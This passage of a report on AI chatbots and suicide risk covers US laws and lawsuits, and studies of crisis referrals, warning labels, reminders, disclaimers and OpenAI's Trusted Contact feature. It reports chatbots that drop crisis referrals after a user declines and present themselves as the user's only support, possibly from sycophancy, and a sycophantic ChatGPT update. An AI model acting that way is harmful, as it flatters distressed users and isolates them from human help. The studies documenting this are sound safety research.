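If that account is accurate, an alert to other people helped protect her, but only after the chatbot had made things worse for months. Both sides of the wider dispute could cite the case.

Emma's lawyers are also suing under California's SB 243, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). Google could argue that a search feature is not a companion chatbot. It could also argue that the law does not protect Emma, who lives in North Carolina, because the law defines an operator as someone who offers a platform to "a user in the state". A ruling on either point would help clarify how far the law reaches.

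Regulators can also act before a court rules. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess their companion chatbots' effects on children. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million that year, partly because the app had no effective age checks.

### What young people could lose

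Critics of age limits worry about teenagers who have nobody else to talk to. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children, in October 2025, he thought its restrictions were so broad that they could lead to a total ban for minors. A teenager who loses access to a large company's chatbot may also lie about their age or move to a small app with no crisis protocol.

Supporters of the newer laws can answer that New York bans features but leaves chatbots legal, so a 15-year-old could still ask one how to cope with a panic attack or find a counsellor. That answer is good for advice but weaker for companionship, because a chatbot that isn't allowed to remember yesterday's conversation or ask how someone feels offers much less to a lonely teenager. This is a loss only if the relationship was helping, and for many users nobody knows whether it was.

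A law could also require companies that remove access to do so gradually and with human support, which would cost far less than restoring access for everyone. Character.AI gave its younger users less than a month's notice, and if the company finds no buyer, its remaining users could lose their chatbots too.

Age checks also raise privacy concerns. They may require a face scan or an identity document from people who chose a chatbot because it felt anonymous. New York requires operators to offer more than one method of checking age. At least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check unless a law requires them to keep it. These limits are useful, but users still have to trust companies to obey them.

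Mandatory parental alerts intrude further. They could save a child whose parents would respond with care, and Adam's parents learned of his conversations only after he died. But alerts could also endanger a child whose distress comes from abuse at home. Even teenagers with kind parents may stop confiding in the chatbot if they expect an alert, and then it could not detect their distress or alert their parents. Sending the alert to a trained professional instead when abuse is suspected would address the worst cases.

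### Whether lawmakers have chosen the right duties

Partnership on AI has warned that laws may require measures that no evidence supports. California and New York require reminders every three hours, while China's draft would require them every two, and none of the three laws includes a reason for its interval. A legal duty can also remain in force despite evidence against it, since legislatures change rules more slowly than companies change products.

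Supporters reply that companies do not wait for trials either. OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025 without testing for that fault. Demanding proof from lawmakers but not from developers would leave users at risk in the meantime. That justifies acting early, but not fixing a particular reminder or banner in law. Audits and risk assessments have an advantage because they can show which measures work, provided outside researchers can see the results.

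New York's bans may also face constitutional challenges. A rule against replies framed as personal opinions restricts what a chatbot can say, and the *Garcia* ruling left open whether such output is protected speech. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

Critics of the 2025 laws also fear that companies will defend themselves, in court and in public, by saying that they showed every banner the law required. OpenAI already cites its referrals in *Raine*, although no law required them when Adam was using ChatGPT.

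SB 243 addresses part of this problem. Its duties are "cumulative" to those under other laws and do not relieve an operator of them, so a family can still sue over a defective design even if the chatbot showed every referral on time. However, the company could cite its compliance to a jury as evidence that it took care.

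## Does a crisis referral lead to help?

OpenAI cites more than 100 crisis referrals in its defence in *Raine*, and California will require companion chatbot operators to count theirs. These counts measure how often a chatbot pointed users to help. A user gets useful help only if the chatbot shows the referral, the user notices it, the user decides to act on it, the service answers, and the contact does some good. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, only about a third of referrals would end in useful help. The largest known losses occur after the chatbot shows the referral and before the user calls.

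### How a chatbot finds a helpline

A crisis number is useful only in the right country, and helplines close or change their details. ThroughLine, a company that supplies helpline information to online services, keeps a directory of more than 1,500 helplines in over 170 countries and checks it daily. A chatbot company can connect its product to the directory so that a user in Brazil sees a Brazilian helpline.

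According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the company's systems look for signs of distress in what users type and in the pages they visit with Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A small message such as "Help is available" may then appear, and the user can reach a local helpline with one click.

When a user clicks through to the helpline, OpenAI does not pass on the conversation, and the counsellor cannot see the user's account. This protects privacy, but someone who has just spent an hour explaining their situation to ChatGPT has to start again with a stranger. One click is less work than dialling a number, but it still falls short of a warm handoff.

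Character.AI also worked with ThroughLine, and with Koko, a support service that features in two of the trials below. But a tester for Crisis Now needed several clicks to reach those resources from a chat with a Character.AI companion. The same tester found that ChatGPT gave mental health resources in text mode but not in voice mode, although both ran on GPT-4o at the time. So a company can have a good directory and still fail to show it to users.

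None of the main chatbot companies appears to publish how many users contact a service after a referral. OpenAI says it does not monitor people's conversations with crisis lines, but it could count clicks on its own button without reading those conversations. California's annual reports won't include this figure either, because they will count only referrals.

### What chatbots do when the user says no

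*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what follows a referral. "Therapeutic redirection" means urging someone to seek human help. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation had three phases.

1. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, using one of 15 statements adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts of suicide, and five expressed an intention to act.
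2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times.
3. The user asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

The researchers counted how many refusals a chatbot received before it replied without a referral, and called this number its persistence. They defined a referral broadly, so suggesting the user talk to a friend, telling them not to be alone, and mentioning a crisis line in passing all counted.

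Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending crisis support after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through only 0.01. Eight chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still gave a referral after the tenth refusal.

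The table gives results for six of the chatbots. The barriers and safety columns show percentages of replies after a refusal, and the other two show percentages of conversations.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked what stood in the way of getting help | Asked about safety | Returned to the referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
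| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 1.6% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe and almost never offered to keep talking. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety and offered to keep talking in every reply, but it stopped mentioning anyone else who could help.

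The persistence score also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that paused for one message to listen from one that stopped making referrals altogether, because the refusal phase ended at the first reply without a referral. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both dropped the referral early, but after the change of subject, Claude repeated it in about three-quarters of conversations and DeepSeek hardly ever did.

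The chatbots rarely asked why the user did not want help, although gatekeeper training treats this question as a central part of persuading someone to accept it. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers. Three very persistent chatbots produced about half of the 8,818 replies, so they heavily influence the overall rate. But even GLM 5.3, which did best, asked about barriers in only 12.2% of its replies after a refusal.

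Chatbots that gave up on the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was strong (−0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), and it held when the researchers compared only the replies to the first refusal. In one of the scripted refusals, the user says that the chatbot is the only one they can talk to. A chatbot that answers by promising to be there, without suggesting anyone else, may confirm that belief.

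The choice of chatbot mattered much more than how much danger the user described. Chatbots kept making the referral through an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a stated intention to act. Severity made more difference after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68.4% of the conversations that had begun with an intention to act and 40.0% of those that had begun with passive thoughts.

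Nepal and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Most of the change was at OpenAI, where persistence fell by about half in both pairs. The two Claude pairs started close to zero, and the Gemini pair fell only slightly from near the maximum.

The researchers don't know the reason. Companies may have listened to users who dislike repeated referrals. It could also be sycophancy, since someone who wants to keep talking is likely to give a better rating to a reply that lets them.

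The study used a simulated user instead of real people, and it never explained a refusal, hesitated or relented, as a real person might. The researchers also connected to the models directly, without the instructions, filters and banners that companies add to their apps, so someone whose chatbot has stopped mentioning a crisis line may still see a banner on the screen. A language model coded the content of the replies, and one person checked a sample of 100.

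More basically, nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be when a user refuses a referral. Giving up after one refusal is hard to defend when the user has just said they intend to act, but repetition can wear people out, as it did one respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey. The study shows that newer models behave differently from older ones, but only evidence from real users could show whether they are worse.

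Chatbots are also less certain to give a referral outside a script like this one. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. The chatbot in Sentio's study often named no specific resource either. Nepal and colleagues' simulated users stated their suicidal thoughts in the first message, which probably makes a referral about as likely as it can be. People who only hint at such thoughts, or who take an hour to mention them, may not receive one.

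### How many people act on a referral

The clearest count of what people do with a crisis number on a screen comes from search engines. For *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) ran an advertisement in the United States for 16 days in 2019. It appeared when people searched Google for suicide-related terms, and it led to a page with a link to the national hotline. Google displayed it 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and called the hotline 101 times, or once per 163 displays (0.61%).

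This was a success by advertising standards, with a rate about five times the industry average and a cost of less than $14 per call. But more than 99% of displays did not lead to a call.

Some of that loss comes from inattention. People tend to ignore anything on a web page that looks like a banner, a habit known as banner blindness. Google shows its own crisis banner for some of these searches, so some people who called through the advertisement had probably skipped the banner above it.

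The 0.61% may be too low for chatbots. One person could see the advertisement many times, and some of the searchers may have been students or worried relatives. A chatbot's referral comes during a conversation about the user's own feelings, which should make it harder to ignore.

People who have just reported suicidal thoughts often don't take the next step towards getting help. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% score in the range for severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. They were already on the helpline's website, so not knowing where to find help can hardly be the main reason so few visit that page.

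A crisis referral may not lead to help because people with suicidal thoughts tend to refuse or avoid help, which psychologists call "help negation". One explanation is that distress distorts thinking. Someone who feels hopeless expects help to fail, and avoiding the conversation brings immediate relief. If so, referrals are least effective for the people in the most distress.

The evidence that people at higher risk are less likely to use a referral is mixed. In a second campaign that Onie and colleagues ran in Australia in 2022, people who searched for the highest-risk terms were the least likely to click on the advertisement (3.5%, against 6.3% of those searching for help). But those who clicked were more likely than people with lower-risk searches to use what the website offered. In the Dutch study, severity did not predict who used a link to the helpline, though everyone compared already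 had severe suicidal thoughts. Help negation may explain why so few people in crisis accept a referral, but it may not help much to predict which of them will.

Convincing people that calling a crisis line is sensible may not be enough to get them to call either. Nepal and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review by Gulliver and colleagues of programmes that encourage people to seek help for depression, anxiety and distress. On average, the programmes improved attitudes towards seeking help but did not get more people to seek it.

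It is also unclear whether people who confide in chatbots are inclined to turn to other people at all. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends, family or professionals. Their intention to use a chatbot correlated positively with their intention to use anonymous online sources, but had no clear relationship with their intention to approach people they knew or professionals as a group.

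When the researchers adjusted for people's general willingness to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to approach friends and more inclined to approach a partner. With only 58 participants, either result could be due to chance, and people may not act on their intentions. Still, the study fits the idea that chatbots appeal to people who want anonymity. For them, a text service that does not ask for a name may be a better referral than a relative or a clinic.

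### Whether it helps to ask what is in the way

When someone declines a referral, a chatbot could ask why and respond to the reason. Researchers have tested this idea, though not in a modern chatbot.

The first trial took place on Koko, where anonymous users help one another to think differently about stressful situations. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied 39,450 people who joined over six weeks in 2017. Koko randomly assigned each of them to one of two versions of the service. Of these users, 1,580 later wrote a post that Koko's classifiers or moderators flagged as a possible crisis.

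Both versions then showed the person a list of crisis services, and one version did nothing more. The other asked how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". It asked everyone else what was putting them off. The most common answers were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), did not want anyone to call the police (42.5%) or felt their thoughts were too intense (30.7%). Some did not trust professionals or did not have a phone.

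Koko responded to each worry with a few sentences. For example, it told people who were afraid of the police that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

Koko sent a follow-up survey, which people typically began about 11 hours after seeing the list. Among those who answered, 48.9% of people who had received the fuller version said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of people who had seen only the list. But only 41.3% of participants answered. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and Koko would have to give the fuller version to about 23 people for one more person to use a service.

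The trial also suggests that a refusal is often not final. Of the people who told Koko they were unlikely to use the services and later answered the survey, 43.3% reported using one. Real people may change their minds later, which Nepal and colleagues' scripted user could not do.

People who named the service they had used chose a text line at least three times as often as a suicide hotline. That makes sense for people who say they just want to chat, and any chatbot that still puts a phone number first could easily put a text line first instead.

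These results are self-reported. Among survey respondents who had told Koko that it had misread their post and that they were not in crisis, 40.7% still reported using a crisis service. Many of them may have been hiding their distress at first, or some may have reported contacts that never happened. Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko.

*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports the second trial, in which Morris also took part. The trial tested a one-minute exercise on Koko with people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Of those who received the exercise, 78.0% said they had used the resources Koko gave them, compared with 38.6% of those who received only the usual crisis number. Hopelessness also fell more in the exercise group over the next ten minutes. But each group was reporting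 on the resources it had received, so the trial does not show that twice as many people contacted a crisis line.

A trial run by the Dutch helpline should worry supporters of this approach. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who were not very likely to contact the helpline, and asked them all why. Half then received general advice. The others received a message that addressed their own reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could choose between a button for the helpline and a button to leave.

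Among the 772 people who completed the trial, 33.1% of those who received the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who received general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. People who received the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but nobody could check whether they did.

The Dutch result deserves more weight than Koko's on whether such messages get people to a helpline straight away, because it is based on recorded clicks rather than people's memory. But everyone in the Dutch trial had to say what was holding them back, whereas on Koko only people given the fuller version did. Asking that question may be what helps. If so, the Dutch trial would show no effect, because both groups answered it.

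The button may matter too. About a third of each group used it, while fewer than a tenth of people who take the ordinary self-test go to the contact page. This comparison is rough because people who volunteer for a study differ from other visitors, but it suggests that a clear choice at the right moment could do more than a well-written argument. That is a point in favour of OpenAI's one-click design.

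### What happens after someone makes contact

OpenAI tells users that talking to a crisis counsellor "significantly reduces feelings of distress" and can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts. This is plausible but difficult to prove, because people tend to call at their worst moments and some would feel better an hour later anyway. Leaving half the callers unanswered for comparison would be unethical.

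Crisis lines often refer callers to other services. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers 24 studies of services that are easy to use, nine of them about telephone crisis lines. It includes a study by Gould and colleagues of 376 callers to the US national lifeline. Of the callers in crisis whom counsellors referred to mental health care, 44% went on to use it. The rest faced the same kinds of obstacles that keep people from calling a crisis line, including cost and doubts about treatment.

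The 44% also includes people who would have got care without the call. Callers who had health insurance or were already in treatment were more likely to use mental health services afterwards. When a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line, the counsellor there can refer them on to other services, but this second referral works best for people who already have some access to care.

Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, reports that the Irish messaging service is hearing from more young people referred by chatbots, and that they arrive more distressed. They take longer to calm, and when the service cannot calm them, it contacts the emergency services.

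This shows that some people act on a chatbot's referral. The higher distress has at least two explanations. Chatbots may be reaching people in serious danger who would never have contacted a helpline on their own, or people may be spending so long with a chatbot that they are in a worse state by the time they contact anyone. Asking each person how long they had been talking to the chatbot would help distinguish between these explanations.

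Callers in greater distress also take up more of a counsellor's time, and OpenAI already warns on its help page that lines can be busy. Warm handoffs would add to counsellors' workload.

The evidence for warm handoffs, including the research on adolescents that Saltz and Leibowicz cite, comes mainly from settings where humans both make and receive the referral. Related evidence comes from care after a suicide attempt, where missed follow-up appointments are a common problem. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* (2026) found that seven of the interventions it covered emphasized connecting patients to further treatment. One gave families a case manager who coordinated and scheduled their appointments.

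Some of the brief interventions in the review reduced later suicide attempts. A World Health Organization trial found fewer deaths among people who received a brief intervention, but no overall effect on repeat attempts. These interventions did more than refer people to a service, and several sessions with a professional may account for much of the benefit. The results are therefore weak grounds for assuming that a chatbot could do as well by opening a chat window to a crisis line.

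### Following 1,000 referrals

The table shows what would happen if a chatbot showed a crisis referral to 1,000 different people, using three measured rates of uptake. One rate comes from Onie and colleagues' US advertisement, and the other two come from the two versions of Koko in the 2019 trial. People who did not answer the survey are counted as not having used a service. Noticing the referral and deciding to act on it share a row because none of these studies measured them separately.

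| Step | Source of the rate | At the advertisement's rate | At the rate for Koko's list alone | At the rate for Koko's fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the referral | Assumed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contact a service | Measured: 0.61%, 16.1% or 20.5% | 6 | 161 | 205 |
| Get through to a counsellor | Assumed: 80% | 5 | 129 | 164 |
| Receive a referral to further care | Assumed: 50% | 2 | 65 | 82 |
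| Use that care | Measured: 44% | 1 | 28 | 36 |

Between one and 36 people in 1,000 end up in further care. None of the rates comes from a chatbot, so this is not an estimate of what chatbot referrals achieve. Some of these people would have found help without the referral. The last row leaves out people who needed only the conversation with the counsellor, who could be most of those who got through.

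The example is more useful for showing that uptake is the unknown that matters most. If all contacts reached a counsellor instead of 80%, the final numbers would rise by a quarter. Using the uptake rate of Koko's list instead of the advertisement's multiplies them by 26. The fuller version adds a further 27%, or nothing if the Dutch trial is the better guide.

The same uncertainty makes it hard for crisis services to plan. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT gave each of them one referral a week, about 7,300 would go to helplines every week at the advertisement's rate, and about 194,000 at the rate for Koko's list.

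OpenAI could narrow this range quickly by publishing how many people see its helpline message and how many click on it. It could also ask a random half of those who decline what is putting them off, then compare how many in each half later click.

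## Do warnings, reminders and opt-in contacts reach people at risk?

Crisis referrals usually appear after a user has mentioned suicide. Lawmakers and companies hope that warnings and break reminders will work earlier, before a user comes to depend on a chatbot or stays up all night with it. Alerts to a chosen contact come later than warnings and reminders, but the user has to set them up in advance.

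### Telling people that a chatbot is not human

"I am not human" reminders are based on the idea that people who keep in mind that a chatbot isn't human will trust it less and become less attached to it. New York also requires companion chatbot operators to tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), an interview with the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo.

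Adults mostly seem to know they are talking to a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a program that argued for a government policy. One group saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and 97.8% of them remembered it. But at least 98% of the group without a label also knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

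Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels in more personal conversations. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners above the chat. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or make amends.

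The table compares each label with no label.

| What the label disclosed | Subject of the chat | Views of the chatbot | The chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI | Policy | No meaningful change in warmth | Opinions moved 13.1 points out of 100 (12.6 with no label) |
| It is AI, not human | Personal dispute | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| It may agree with users even when they are wrong | Personal dispute | Less trust and less wish to return | No reliable change |
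| The same, plus harm to relationships and well-being | Personal dispute | Less trust, less wish to return and lower perceived quality | No reliable change |
| It aims to persuade, and these are its instructions | Policy | Colder and more manipulative | Opinions moved 6.3 points |

The warnings about sycophancy lowered trust only slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.18 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary). People who were warned that the chatbot might flatter them still felt about as right as everyone else. A small benefit is still possible, because the true reduction in how right people felt could be as large as a fifth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners weakened that feeling.

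The policy experiment was more encouraging. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its aim, its influence on them fell by half. That disclosure was more specific than a warning that a chatbot "may" agree too readily, and it told participants something they didn't know.

Another possible explanation is that people resist being pushed towards someone else's opinion, but a sycophantic chatbot pushes them further towards their own. For a warning that the chatbot tends to agree with users to help someone who is convinced that nobody cares about them, that person has to decide that both they and the chatbot are wrong. If so, even a very specific warning may do little for people whose chatbot confirms their hopelessness.

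Each experiment involved a single short chat, and neither recruited people in crisis. Months of daily use could make a warning easier to ignore, or could give users time to notice the behaviour it describes.

### Whether reminders can hurt isolated users

Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises the paper.

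They first argue that knowing a companion is artificial does not prevent attachment. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a single AI companion over more than a year of isolation and stress. The user knew it was not human but still felt rejected and experienced something like grief when an update made the companion colder.

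Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think a reminder could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or turn a whole school against them. Reminding them that they are talking to a machine may therefore encourage them to reveal more, and confiding in anyone tends to increase closeness.

The two researchers worry most that reminders could cause distress. Some users draw comfort from a companion chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, so a reminder that it isn't could make them feel lonelier. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to be with the chatbot. They cite a young person who had expressed this longing and died by suicide, but that death doesn't show what effect a reminder would have.

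Research on empathy gives their concern some support. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another in which people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. In the second study, though, people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labeled.

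These results concern people who may not know who wrote a reply. Someone who has used Replika for months already knows that the replies come from an AI, so a reminder gives them no new information. In the experiment on personal disputes, people who saw the plain "AI, not human" banner felt just as understood as those who saw no banner. For most users, then, a reminder probably has little effect, good or bad. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about a lonely minority whom these experiments did not study separately, and their prediction about that group remains untested.

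Supporters of disclosure can reply that openness about being a machine may work better as part of a chatbot's whole manner than as an occasional notice. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated a "relational" chatbot and a "transparent" one. They felt less close to the transparent one (2.83 against 3.62) and trusted it slightly less (3.64 against 3.95), but did not find it significantly less helpful. These first impressions suggest that a chatbot can be useful without seeming like a close friend, but they don't show which style leads to dependence over months. They also offer little support for reminders, because changing a chatbot's manner is a design change that its developer has to make.

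Reminders may also help people who don't realize that a chatbot is AI, such as young children. They are less likely to help someone with a delusion that the chatbot is conscious, because people hold on to delusions despite contrary evidence. Such a person could also accept that the chatbot is AI and still believe it has feelings.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want researchers to find out how to word them, when to send them and when to pause them. A fixed legal interval makes pausing difficult. If the three hours run out just as a user is describing suicidal thoughts, the operator has to interrupt to say that no human is listening. Letting operators delay the reminder until the subject changes would avoid this with almost no downside.

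### The decline of medical disclaimers

A medical disclaimer is a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor or is not qualified to give medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, 100 of them about mental health. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

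A newer count, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 invented cases, such as depression, insomnia and recent bereavement. Disclaimers appeared in 11% of the answers. The share was 14% when the question came from a patient or a relative and 6% when it came from a clinician. Twenty-one models added a disclaimer to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91%.

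The two studies used different models and questions, so the rise from 0.97% to 11% does not mean that disclaimers are coming back. Both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in the newer study it gave a disclaimer in only 12% of its answers to patients. The rate evidently depends a great deal on what people ask.

Advice to consult a professional is much more common, appearing in 95% of answers to patients and relatives in the newer study. An AI judge did the counting, though, and human coders who checked a sample were stricter. Sharma and colleagues did not count such advice as a disclaimer, so the steep decline they found in disclaimers does not mean that models stopped recommending doctors.

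For a distressed user, the advice is probably more useful than the disclaimer, because it gives them something to do and not just a reason to discount what they have read. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer. That could help someone who mistakes a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion, but the experiments on warning labels give little reason to expect it to change what many people do.

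### Break reminders and time limits

ChatGPT has shown break reminders since 4 August 2025, when OpenAI announced them in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). A pop-up tells the user they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Neither of its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", mentions stopping. OpenAI said the reminder would appear during "long sessions" but did not say how long that meant, and it gave no figures on whether people who saw the pop-up left sooner.

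The case for reminders is that chatbots lack the usual signals that a conversation should end, such as a friend getting tired. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that AI companions are available at any hour and that users need not worry about annoying them by coming back often.

A timer that measures continuous use can miss heavy users. Suppose a teenager chats for four hours a day, about as long as Adam Raine allegedly did in March 2025. A three-hour timer like California's produces one reminder if they chat in one sitting, but none if they chat in four separate one-hour sessions. Counting the day's total would fix this.

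Research on smartphones suggests that reminders could also be improved by giving the exact time spent ("three hours and ten minutes") instead of "a while". *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) asked people during phone sessions whether they intended to stop, then compared their answers with what they did. Many participants said they decided mainly by how long they had already been on the phone, but they may have misjudged that time. An exact figure would correct such a mistake.

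But some participants were relaxing or enjoying themselves and saw no problem to correct. Someone who finds relief in a chatbot at two in the morning may also see no problem, even if the lost sleep is making them worse.

Stronger obstacles have had some success on social media. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, review studies of time limits, lockouts, delays and reminders of people's goals. These measures reduced distraction and mindless scrolling and helped people use technology more deliberately, but they also annoyed users.

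These findings may not carry over to people in distress. Scrolling is often automatic, and many people are glad when something interrupts it. A person typing out a painful experience is acting on purpose and may have nobody else to tell.

Chen and Gero also tested obstacles in a chatbot, giving 24 people short writing tasks and six versions that were deliberately awkward to use. One hid its replies and revealed them for only 15 seconds at a time. People took longer over the task with each of the six than with an ordinary chatbot.

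This is only indirect evidence, because the participants had a task to finish and the researchers were trying to keep them thinking rather than make them leave. But it suggests that slowing a chatbot down may lengthen a session if the user is determined to carry on. The researchers also considered much longer waits for each reply but dropped the idea, partly because it might feel like a punishment.

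A time limit does not depend on persuasion, so it can reduce time on one app, but the user can open another. It can also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, which would have the same effect as the hard stop that many clinicians oppose. A company could reduce that risk by warning users well before the limit and keeping crisis support open after it. A pop-up that users can dismiss is less risky but is unlikely to end the conversations where a break matters most.

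### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began releasing Trusted Contact in May 2026. Its announcement and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the following steps.

1. An adult user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one other adult, giving an email address and preferably a phone number too.
2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation that explains the role. The feature stays off unless they accept within a week.
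3. If automated systems later detect talk of suicide that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. Specially trained staff review what the user wrote. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

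The notice to the user could be the most useful step. A user who knows that ChatGPT may soon contact a friend has a reason to call the friend first, and the suggested opening lines make that easier. The notice also means that OpenAI does not contact anyone without the user's knowledge.

In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, a study of a chatbot for people awaiting treatment for eating disorders, participants with experience of the illness wanted the chatbot to tell users at the start that it would alert others if it found a risk. But some people will say less after being told this. A ChatGPT user who sees such a notice might also remove their opt-in contact, which they can do at any time.

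Human review should prevent many false alarms. A friend who receives several may stop taking the alerts seriously. But review takes time, and OpenAI's target of an hour, though quick for a human service, is slow for someone who intends to act immediately. The contact may also be asleep or at work when the message arrives. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone.

Few people may know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter checked with her editor and several other ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had not told any of them about the feature. A colleague then opened a new account and was shown how to choose a voice but not a contact. When she asked about Trusted Contact by name, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app.

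OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, though the company was working on it. It also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

A handful of people connected with one newsroom can't show how often ChatGPT mentions its opt-in contact feature. But telling all users about it beforehand is much better than suggesting it to someone who is already suicidal, because the feature doesn't work until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside found the set-up simple when she tried it, but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset.

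### Parental controls

Alerts about teenagers go to their parents. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a parent can link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over by email invitation. The parent can then adjust the rules for how ChatGPT responds to the teenager, switch off memory and chat history, and receive a notification if the system detects acute distress. The rules for teenagers are on by default, so parents do not have to enable them.

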